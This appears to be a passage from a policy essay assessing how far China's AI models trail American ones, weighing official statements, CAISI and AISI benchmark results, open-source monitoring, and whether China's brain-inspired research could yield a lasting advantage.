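| Sept 2025 | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | Fair for those tasks, too strong overall |
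| Jan 2026 | Donald Trump | Behind "by a lot" | 7 months on average | Gap too long |
| Jan 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Six months behind | 7 months on average | Close |
| Mid-2026 | Sacks, by then without his White House title | Six to nine months behind | 6 months for GLM-5.2, by CAISI's tests | Close |

Three of the seven statements made China look further behind than it was, two made it look closer, and two were about right. The government statements tended to understate China's progress, because Trump and Lutnick both exaggerated the American lead. The three company figures were split evenly across the three groups. But seven statements are a small sample, and journalists are more likely to repeat a striking claim than a careful one. Epoch AI did not publish its average until January 2026, so most of the speakers could not have read it.

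Schmidt's error was the most serious. He had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, whose 2021 report influenced American policy towards China, and he called a lead of two or three years "an eternity". He later admitted the mistake, saying in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* that Chinese companies had just released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". He then overstated their progress, saying they seemed to have caught up or to be very close. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, was still nearly ten months behind on one index.

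Trump's claim is harder to judge because he didn't say what he was comparing. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that when Sacks gave his estimate in June 2025, the White House explained that it covered only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Trump's "by a lot" is reasonable for chips, and Tuquero rated the statement half true.

Lutnick's remark was based on tests of DeepSeek alone, and it quickly went out of date as a judgement about China. Five weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI found to be the most capable Chinese model up to then.

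The intelligence agencies were more cautious. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said China aimed to replace the United States as world leader by 2030. The agencies had said much the same about China's aims in 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The 2026 assessment doesn't estimate the gap between the two countries in months, though a classified version might.

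The Pentagon's annual report on China has a different weakness, which is delay. The Pentagon was right that Chinese progress on language models "narrowed the performance gap" in 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025), but it published the report in late December 2025, after another year of Chinese models had appeared.

Congress had better information. In March, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) told lawmakers that the gap had "narrowed dramatically in 2025", with the best American models still a step ahead. The following month, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", and also noted their shortage of computing power in written testimony. Both statements fit the test results. On this record, political leaders sometimes boasted about the American lead, but the specialists who advised them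 did not generally understate China's progress.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

Before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, many estimates of the American lead were much longer than later tests indicated. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) mentions estimates of up to five years, without saying who made them.

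JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls DeepSeek's R1 a "forcing event" that revealed a much narrower gap than people had thought. It blames the surprise on a lack of openness, arguing that neither government, nor the companies in either country, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. This is persuasive about constraints such as access to chips, but less so about progress, because DeepSeek had released V3 for anyone to test and published a technical paper on it the month before. The surprise therefore came at least partly from people paying too little attention to public information.

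Sacks responded that China was "hot on our heels", according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He also said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the network that it knew Chinese companies were constantly trying to distill its models. That suggests American laboratories were already watching their Chinese rivals, even if DeepSeek's result surprised some of the American laboratories' staff.

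### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The case for a second surprise is weaker. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Sacks called it "concerning", noting that a Chinese model had topped Frontend Code Arena for the first time. The arena ranks models on coding the part of a program that users see. K3 cost roughly 40 per cent less than its American rivals, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

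Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, "to the surprise of many in Washington". Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported a similar view from analysts. Both write for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chow's article discloses this and mentions a new Alibaba model as part of the same advance.

But although first place on a coding leaderboard was new, K3's overall lag of about three months at its release was close to that of the best Chinese models in June. Anyone who followed Artificial Analysis's indexes would have expected that lag.

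A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published tests in which K3 scored less than half the American average on writing attack code. But because of how the testers had to host K3, they ran only some of their evaluations on it, and their overall estimate of its capability rested on a single benchmark, according to TechInformed. They also switched off safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. That is fair for comparing capability, but the results don't show which model would be more useful to a criminal. Even so, they showed that the gap could not be "weeks" for every skill.

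Some officials anticipated China's progress in cyber capabilities. In May 2026, Sacks said that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and the model showed such capabilities in AISI's simulated network attacks.

A proper count of surprises would also include Chinese models that did worse than expected. Those seldom make headlines, so the West looks more consistently surprised by China's progress than it was. DeepSeek V4, for example, did much worse on the American government's tests than its developer's results had suggested. Ryan Fedasiuk, the think-tank analyst who had said the gap was approaching weeks, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

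The public record is too thin to show that China has repeatedly surprised the heads of Western laboratories. Hassabis said in January 2026 that China was only months behind, and K3 fitted that estimate. He was more doubtful that Chinese companies could make scientific breakthroughs, and blamed "mindset" more than talent or hardware, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That may be an underestimate, but a model that matches American test scores a few months later doesn't settle whether Chinese companies can make such breakthroughs.

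### Was the government's test of DeepSeek V4 fair?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 is an obvious test of whether the American government understates China's progress, because it put China further behind than other testers did. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose head had used its previous DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". There are two main objections to the V4 evaluation.

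Outsiders can't check some of CAISI's tests. Of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported, V4 was far behind GPT-5.5 on three: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The average gap was 35 percentage points on those three and 4 on the other six. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects. The hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only reported test in their subject, so each would make up a fifth of the total. PortBench shares its subject with one other test and would make up a tenth. Together, the three carry half the weight among the nine reported benchmarks.

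The eight-month figure depends heavily on tests that other groups can't fully repeat, and CAISI estimated V4's score on the hacking puzzles from a sample of them. The result may still be right, because harder and private tests are less likely to hide a gap. CAISI promised to publish more about PortBench, which would help other groups check the figure.

The other objection is to CAISI's cost comparison, which excluded American models that were significantly weaker than V4 on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. This removed the expensive American models against which V4 would look like the best bargain. The comparison suits a customer who wants the cheapest model of V4's standard, but it doesn't show how much a company could save by replacing a leading American model.

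The cost comparison also left out PortBench, because its scoring didn't suit CAISI's method, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical fault. It covered only tasks that both models solved. V4 was still cheaper on most of the remaining benchmarks. In September 2025, NIST had reported that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. CAISI was therefore willing to publish a result that had moved in China's favour.

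CAISI responds to the suspicion of bias by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on the results. That rules out the simplest kind of cheating, which is to run many benchmarks and publish only the unflattering ones. The set could still have favored American models from the start, since CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek was weakest at software engineering and hacking. But a government body concerned with security has good reason to test those skills whichever country does better.

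Britain's AISI, using its own tests, found V4 more than seven months behind on a simulated network attack, which makes deliberate understatement less likely. Eight months is a defensible estimate of V4's lag, though it is at the high end and relies heavily on a few difficult tests.

### Who keeps track of Chinese science

The third claim is that governments pay too little attention to open sources, such as journals and company websites. CSET argues that American monitoring of foreign science is "fragmentary, secrets-based" and leaves the country open to technical surprise. In its view, American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, while China's agencies turn to them first.

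Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said in written evidence for a 2022 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that more than 60,000 open-source collectors and analysts had helped China's rapid rise in science and technology. According to CSET, he told the senators that, to his knowledge, no part of the American government did comparable work. He asked for several hundred analysts, some based in the regions, to follow new technology and warn of unwanted transfers.

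Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, proposed an organisation to do this. They note that the United States' share of the world's research and development has fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than a third now, so more important research happens in other countries. In October 2023, Hannas was still calling for such a centre, outside the intelligence agencies, according to The Washington Times (2023).

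Researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have made related complaints. The US government once ran a widely used service that translated foreign media. In *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, Cheng (2020) says the service's successor largely disappeared from public debate, partly because people could read its work only on approved government computers. In *America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"*, Kakutani (2025) argues that Americans still lack agreed facts about Chinese technology and proposes an official survey based on open sources and declassified intelligence.

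The situation has improved since Murdick spoke, at least for language models. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and NIST says CAISI's duties include assessing foreign AI systems, their adoption and the state of international competition. Britain's AISI follows open-weight models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission looks beyond test scores to how China uses AI in its factories and across the economy.

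Officials say much less publicly about brain-inspired research. The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment covers generative models, military uses and chips, but doesn't mention it. But that section is only about a page long, and the agencies may follow the subject in secret. The government also knows the field from its own research, since it funds the BRAIN Initiative and Sandia uses Intel's neuromorphic machine. Still, CSET seems right that nobody in government regularly publishes an account of this Chinese work.

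There is hardly any evidence on whether Western laboratories understate China's progress. When Hassabis discussed that progress in an interview, he named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which all develop language models. But an interview doesn't reliably show what a laboratory's researchers read, and Chinese groups publish much of their brain-inspired work in English, so Western researchers can read it.

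It is also unclear how much difference better monitoring would have made. Both DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 came from companies that build language models, the part of Chinese AI that Western analysts watch most closely. China's 60,000 collectors did not lead its Politburo to call for general AI before ChatGPT appeared. CSET also has an interest in the question, because it is a centre for open-source analysis. The lack of public monitoring is real, but the surprises so far are not evidence that ignoring brain-inspired AI has harmed the United States.

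### The case that China's progress is overstated

Other researchers think the West exaggerates the Chinese challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used fear of China since 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that his account was just a sales pitch.

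Defence companies made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He may have meant military spending, because figures for private investment show the United States spending more. Chan says Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

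Companies have also cited competition from China to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese rivals get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every policy it proposed.

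Transformer gives good evidence of these motives, but they don't show that the claims are false, and some of the people involved sincerely believe in the danger. The article also discloses connections of its own. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for work at CSET and RAND, two organisations that helped shape American policy on China. The article is based partly on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, so the two are not independent sources.

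The claim that China is close behind can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has used the Chinese threat to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided", and its chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China is nanoseconds behind makes them look pointless. Claiming a large American lead can also be politically useful. Trump told CBS on 13 January 2026 that the United States was ahead by "a tremendous amount", and on the same day his administration let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China.

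Sacks is the clearest example of someone whose policy conclusion doesn't depend on his estimate of the gap. He warned against heavy regulation when he thought China was three to six months behind, and again when he said six to nine, though most measurements showed the gap shrinking over that year. He repeated the warning after K3, a model "at or near the frontier". Axios suggests that his post about K3 was partly a reply to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

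Chinese companies have their own reasons to exaggerate, because good benchmark scores attract customers and investors, and the companies choose which benchmarks to publish. DW reports that Moonshot was planning to list its shares in Hong Kong and that DeepSeek also wanted to go public. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that training on another model's answers is like teaching pupils to pass a test, which can raise scores without the same gain in understanding. But she attributed much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

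China's state media want foreigners to admire the country's AI without fearing it. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) appeared three days before the British and American hacking results. In March 2025, Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* dismissed Western alarm as "a hysterical reaction to China's technological progress". Neither newspaper is a good source for the size of the gap, and neither are most of the American politicians and executives above. Tests by groups that don't sell models deserve more trust, especially when institutes in different countries get similar results.

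### Is China racing to general AI?

China could be making fast progress without aiming at what Silicon Valley calls AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing to build AGI and that China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. He calls the idea of a race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could lead both countries to act as if it were true.

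Transformer sets out most of the evidence for this view. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are useful everywhere but don't give any one country permanent dominance. Above all, the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which it would probably have to do for a state-led attempt at AGI.

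This is strong evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence about what Chinese companies want. Alibaba's chief executive has said he expects AGI and then superintelligence, and the leaders of DeepSeek and Zhipu have similar ambitions. Transformer replies that these companies invest far less than American ones, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. But by November 2026, DeepSeek alone had raised about $15 billion. American companies still spend much more in total, but the difference no longer suggests that Chinese companies aren't serious about AGI.

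Zhu Songchun's state institute and the current five-year plan both aim at some form of general AI, and public money supports those goals. But the sums are small compared with what companies spend on language models, and they are spread across several research directions. This funding doesn't necessarily mean the government is racing towards any of them.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. She argued that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission considers it an open question whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it out of necessity. If necessity is the main reason, the strategy could change once Chinese factories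 make enough good chips.

The word "race" therefore fits some Chinese companies better than it fits the government. American policymakers who assume that Beijing has staked everything on AGI probably overstate its intentions. But it would also be a mistake to conclude from Beijing's plans that Chinese models will fall far behind, since DeepSeek and Moonshot got within months of the frontier without a national programme to build AGI.

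## Can work on neglected approaches give an advantage?

China is unlikely to gain a lasting lead by working on neglected approaches to AI, though a small investment in them can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Language models have not stalled, Western groups work on most of the same alternatives, and rivals could probably copy a method that worked. A more realistic gain would be a cheaper technique that Chinese language-model companies could adopt early.

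### The argument

The case in CSET's January 2025 report comes down to four premises:

1. Language models may stop improving before they reach general AI.
2. Western companies have put so much money into them that they would struggle to switch.
3. China pays for several other routes, and one of them may work.
4. Whoever first has a working alternative gains a lead that lasts.

CSET calls the Western position a "monoculture". It cites Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and so share its mistakes. In the same way, a flaw in one AI design could hold back every company that uses it. CSET also says that commercial interests have already made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches. But it says only that the difference in research "may" give China an advantage. The idea of a self-reinforcing lead comes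 from Hannas and Chang's earlier article on China's 2017 AI plan.

Chinese writers have their own version, 换道超车 (huàndào chāochē), or "changing lanes to overtake". In Xinmin Weekly (2023), the economist Justin Yifu Lin applies the phrase to new energy, big data, AI and life sciences. He thinks China and the rich countries start level in these fields, and that China has the advantage of more skilled people, a large home market and complete supply chains. In the Science and Technology Daily interview edited by 冀, the neuroscientist Zhang Xu says China has the basic conditions to change lanes in brain-inspired AI. *Chinese innovation overtakes by changing lanes*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, uses the phrase for open-weight models.

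Lin's claim is about entering a new industry early, and CKGSB's is about a new way of distributing a familiar technology. Only Zhang's depends on a scientific breakthrough.

### Language models have not stalled

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to increase 90 per cent faster in April 2024, nine months before CSET published its warning. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In May 2026, Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* said that the "brute-force era" was "hitting a wall". Over the following months, AI systems built on language models proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics.

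The critics were partly right about pre-training, though. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pre-training, they were about equally good at predicting text they had not seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anyone who looked only at pre-training would have seen a stall, even though the finished models were getting much better.

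Progress in language models could still stall. *从通用人工智能到超级人工智能还有多远* (杨, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Yicai, lists possible causes, including a shortage of good human-written text, limits on chips and electricity, and the rising cost of each new discovery. If gradual improvement reaches a limit, 杨 expects that developers may turn to spiking networks or to models that learn by acting in the world. That is a sensible reason to keep these approaches in reserve, but the longer language models keep improving, the better an alternative must be to replace them.

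### Western groups fund much of the same work

Large Western companies spend most of their AI money on language models, but they are not the only source of funding. According to Caixin, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build AI that learns mainly by reinforcement learning instead of from human data. The $1.1 billion is about 7.7 billion yuan, more than twice what China's science ministry offered in the whole 2021 round of the China Brain Project.

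The table sets some Chinese projects beside their closest Western counterparts.

| Area | China | United States and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Brain research | China Brain Project, about 630 million yuan a year from the 2021 round | BRAIN Initiative, about 3 billion yuan in 2026 |
| Large neuromorphic machines | Darwin Monkey | Hala Point, SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS |
| Brain-inspired language models | SpikingBrain | A small model adapted for Intel's Loihi 2 |
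| Brain implants | Beinao-1 and Beinao-2 | Neuralink |
| Agents that learn from experience | Tong Tong | Ineffable Intelligence |

These pairs aren't equal in size or quality, and China is ahead in some. Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Hala Point, and SpikingBrain is much larger than the model on Loihi 2. Silver's company also doesn't refute CSET's complaint about universities, because a famous researcher can raise money that an ordinary professor cannot. Still, Western groups have built working examples of nearly all of these approaches, so it is hard to call them neglected in the West.

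Brain-inspired research probably gets less than 1 per cent of China's AI spending, so Chinese companies are as concentrated on the dominant approach as American ones. China differs in its government research grants, where alternatives have a much larger share.

A "brain intelligence" park in Shanghai could raise the Chinese total. Hannas and Chang report that it began in 2018 with a budget of $1.5 billion and was promised $2.85 billion more in 2020. Spread over ten years, the two sums would come to about 3 billion yuan a year, or roughly 2 per cent of what Alibaba alone promised to invest in AI and cloud computing. The amount for research may be much lower, since budgets for such parks often include buildings and company investment.

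### How independent are China's alternatives?

China supports several routes to general AI. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, by then a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the country should explore general AI "in multiple ways", according to CSET. Hannas and colleagues call this openness to different paths China's "signature approach" to AI.

Li Guoqi's group, which built SpikingBrain, shows how this support can help. Some of Li's students feared that the project would fail and delay their graduation, according to 赵. Li thought ordinary grants didn't suit such an uncertain idea, so he applied for stable funding instead. The group sets no aggressive performance targets, and Li encourages students to contradict him. Scientists who must publish quickly to win their next grant have good reason to avoid a project like this, so patient funding can lead to research that otherwise wouldn't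 happen.

However, China's most successful alternatives to language models are the least useful as a backup because they depend on language models themselves. SpikingBrain got nearly all its ability from Alibaba's language models, and many Chinese robots use language models to plan. If language models reached a limit, these projects probably would too. Zhu Songchun's virtual child Tong Tong and Zeng Yi's spiking platform are more independent, but neither has matched language models on a broad set of tests.

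### How long would a lead last?

Hannas and Chang themselves give a reason to doubt that a lead would last. Several leading Chinese scientists had complained that China was weak in basic AI theory. Hannas and Chang replied that this hardly mattered because "theory cannot be embargoed", and it could learn from work done abroad. By the same reasoning, American companies could learn from a Chinese discovery.

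Secrecy may not delay competitors much either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many reasoning tests. SpikingBrain would be even easier to copy because its developers have published both versions.

A lead would last longer if it depended on something harder to copy than an algorithm. Hannas and Chang point to China's "near monopoly" on laboratory monkeys, which could help if the crucial discovery came from experiments on primate brains. Rivals would also take longer to adopt a method that needed a new kind of chip, though China would have to manufacture the chip too. American companies might be slow to notice a discovery in a field they weren't following.

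A lead would compound only if the new AI sped up AI research. So far, language models are the most likely to do that. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. OpenAI benefits if people believe this forecast. But if it is right, language models may discover the next approach themselves, and American companies have the best ones.

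### Solar panels and electric cars

CSET compares China's investment in alternative AI with its investment in solar power. The government decided in the early 2000s to become a world leader in solar panels, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of them. In Peking University's *Justin Yifu Lin* (2026), Lin cites China's rise from a follower in petrol cars to a leader in electric ones as a model for what AI can do for its economy. *Changing the lanes to overtake* (Mai, 2025) treats electric cars, AI and commercial drones as examples of one strategy.

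Solar panels and electric cars already worked when China invested in them. Bell Labs in the United States had demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. CKGSB explains that China's achievement was to build a complete industry around the technology and keep lowering its cost through mass production. IMD's *Four lessons from BYD's rise* similarly says that for BYD, the world's largest maker of electric cars, originality mattered less than carrying out ideas quickly at scale. Mass production can make a working product cheaper, but it can't supply a missing theory of general intelligence.

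The history of electric cars still helps show when changing lanes is likely to work. According to China Daily, officials turned to them because Western companies dominated petrol engines, and the state began a special research project in 2001. In *中国新能源汽车何以实现换道超车*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) write that a country can change lanes in an industry where its companies are already close to the world's best technology, new products can be developed quickly, and skilled people are needed more than expensive equipment. Electric cars fitted this description well. Their makers could develop a new model in one or two years, compared with four to six for a petrol car.

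Brain-inspired computing partly fits the description because it has no dominant design yet and needs skilled people. But Zhang told Science and Technology Daily that such systems take a long time to develop. Language models have short development cycles but need enormous amounts of equipment.

The government could also tell whether its electric-car policy was working, because it could count vehicles. It first paid for research, then for public fleets, then for private purchases, and later reduced its support. By August 2011, 25 pilot cities had on average met only about 40 per cent of their targets for public vehicles, and in 2016 a scandal broke over manufacturers that had invented sales to collect subsidies. Officials could respond to such failures by tightening the rules. There is no comparable count for progress towards a brain-inspired general AI.

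State support alone was not enough, either. Wang and colleagues point out that China also backed petrol cars for more than 40 years without mastering the key technology. They blame policies that protected a few companies from competition and the country's initial lack of capital and expertise.

By 2025, Chinese carmakers were selling roughly 27 million vehicles a year, compared with 25 million for Japanese brands, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Innovation drives nation's EV success* (2026). But this success is weak evidence of a first-mover advantage. Americans invented the modern solar cell, but China won the market decades later. If brain-like chips turn out to be useful, China might make them more cheaply than anyone else, whoever invents them. Cheaper manufacturing would not help much with software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

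Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer precedent. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to develop specialised computers for AI based on formal logic. Its researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the specialised ones found little commercial use.

### What a modest stake is worth

A simple calculation can show when an unlikely project is worth paying for:

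expected gain = p × (v × T + b) − c

Here p is the chance of success, v is the value of each year in which only China has the method, and T is the number of years before rivals copy it. The extra benefit b is what China gains from the discovery even after others have it, and c is the cost.

Suppose China spends 8 billion yuan over ten years, close to what brain-inspired research seems to receive now. Suppose also that the chance of success is 5 per cent and each year of exclusive use is worth 80 billion yuan. Apart from the cost, these numbers are invented. The amounts in the table are in billions of yuan.

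| Situation | Value if it works | 5% of that value | Expected gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy it after three years | 240 | 12 | +4 |
| Rivals copy it after six months | 40 | 2 | −6 |
| Six months, plus 200 from cheaper AI that nobody else would have discovered | 240 | 12 | +4 |
| Six months, but a 90% chance that others would soon have made the same discovery | 60 | 3 | −5 |

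The project is worthwhile if success would give a three-year lead, even with only a 5 per cent chance of success. If the lead is the only benefit counted, the project breaks even at a lead of two years. With a lead of only six months, it would need a 20 per cent chance of success to break even.

China can still benefit from a discovery that rivals copy. If AI became much cheaper for everyone, Chinese hospitals and factories would benefit too. But if someone else would have made the discovery anyway, China could have had most of that benefit without paying for the research. In the last row, only a tenth of the 200 billion counts as a result of the Chinese project. When rivals can copy quickly, a project is therefore worth much more if nobody else is working on the problem. Western researchers are working on most of the same approaches, which weakens the case for China's spending even if the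 research is good.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance of success, which nobody can estimate well. At 1 per cent, the project loses money on average even with a three-year lead. Funding five unrelated projects, each with a 5 per cent chance, raises the chance of at least one success to 23 per cent but costs five times as much. The calculation leaves out useful by-products, though, such as medical devices and scientists who can quickly understand a foreign breakthrough.

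None of this is specific to China. CSET recommends that the American government and institutions support several approaches to general AI, and the same reasoning could justify a modest American programme whether or not China has one.

### Computing power and existing chips

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods able to use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Many AI researchers doubt for this reason that clever alternatives will win. The argument is a serious objection to Zhu's approach, which builds a lot of structure into an agent from the start. It applies less clearly to spiking networks, which are also general learning systems and might improve with more computing power if people could train them efficiently.

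CSET treats AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, as a success for brain-inspired AI. It combined deep learning, inspired by the brain's sensory system, with reinforcement learning, inspired by how animals learn through rewards. But AlphaGo also used a lot of computing power, so it fits Sutton's argument just as well.

The country with more chips may even benefit more from a new idea. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one made-up example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group with few chips might test such an idea, see almost no benefit and give up. The same effect could be hiding the value of a brain-inspired design,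 but finding out would take a larger budget than brain-inspired groups have.

New methods also have to suit the available hardware, which is why SpikingBrain's developers simplified their neurons. China could in principle design its own chips around a different method, but its companies urgently need chips that run today's language models. Zhang told Science and Technology Daily that brain-inspired algorithms could instead get more performance from ordinary processors. He also said that brain-inspired personal computers should reach homes within five years. He gave no test results, and he is helping to set up companies in the field.

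A more efficient method does not change the ratio of computing between two countries if both use it. If American companies have five times as much computing as Chinese ones, and a new method makes every chip ten times as productive, the ratio is still five to one. Advocates are therefore only partly right when they say, as they often do, that a country short of chips has the most to gain from efficiency. China would gain more if the method ran on chips it can make itself, or if it helped companies such as Moonshot serve customers they now have to turn away.

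### Neglected ideas that succeeded

Deep learning is the best example of a neglected idea that succeeded. Neural networks were out of fashion for years, and Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto was one of the few that kept working on them. In 2012 the group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after graphics processors had made it practical to train larger networks.

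But it didn't give Canada a lasting lead. Google bought the group's start-up the following year, and companies around the world quickly adopted the method. Deep learning is also an exceptional case. Most ideas that were unfashionable at the time have stayed that way, and people remember deep learning because it worked.

Brain-inspired ideas can also succeed by becoming part of ordinary models. Reinforcement learning, for example, is now a standard stage in training language models. If spiking research produced a better way to switch off unneeded calculations, language-model developers would probably add it to their existing designs. DeepSeek and Moonshot could do so as easily as their American rivals, and perhaps sooner if the researchers were in Beijing, which would give China a real but temporary benefit.

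### Does recent progress favour new approaches?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing they used. This is encouraging for Chinese companies, which have fewer chips. But Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

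Kaplan's statement is weaker support for a new paradigm, because "algorithmic progress" can include any improvement in how developers train a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate some of these improvements. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period. Changes to the model and the training method made it 3.7 times as efficient, and those included small adjustments, such as to how fast the weights change during training.

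The largest of these experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. If Davidson is right that many algorithms help more at large scale, they may understate how much model design contributes to frontier systems. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

The evidence mostly supports improving the present approach with cleaner data, more efficient transformers and more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the closest of these to a new paradigm, and it succeeded as an addition to language models rather than a replacement for them. A Chinese brain-inspired method could succeed in the same way, but none has yet produced a gain as large as that from reinforcement learning.
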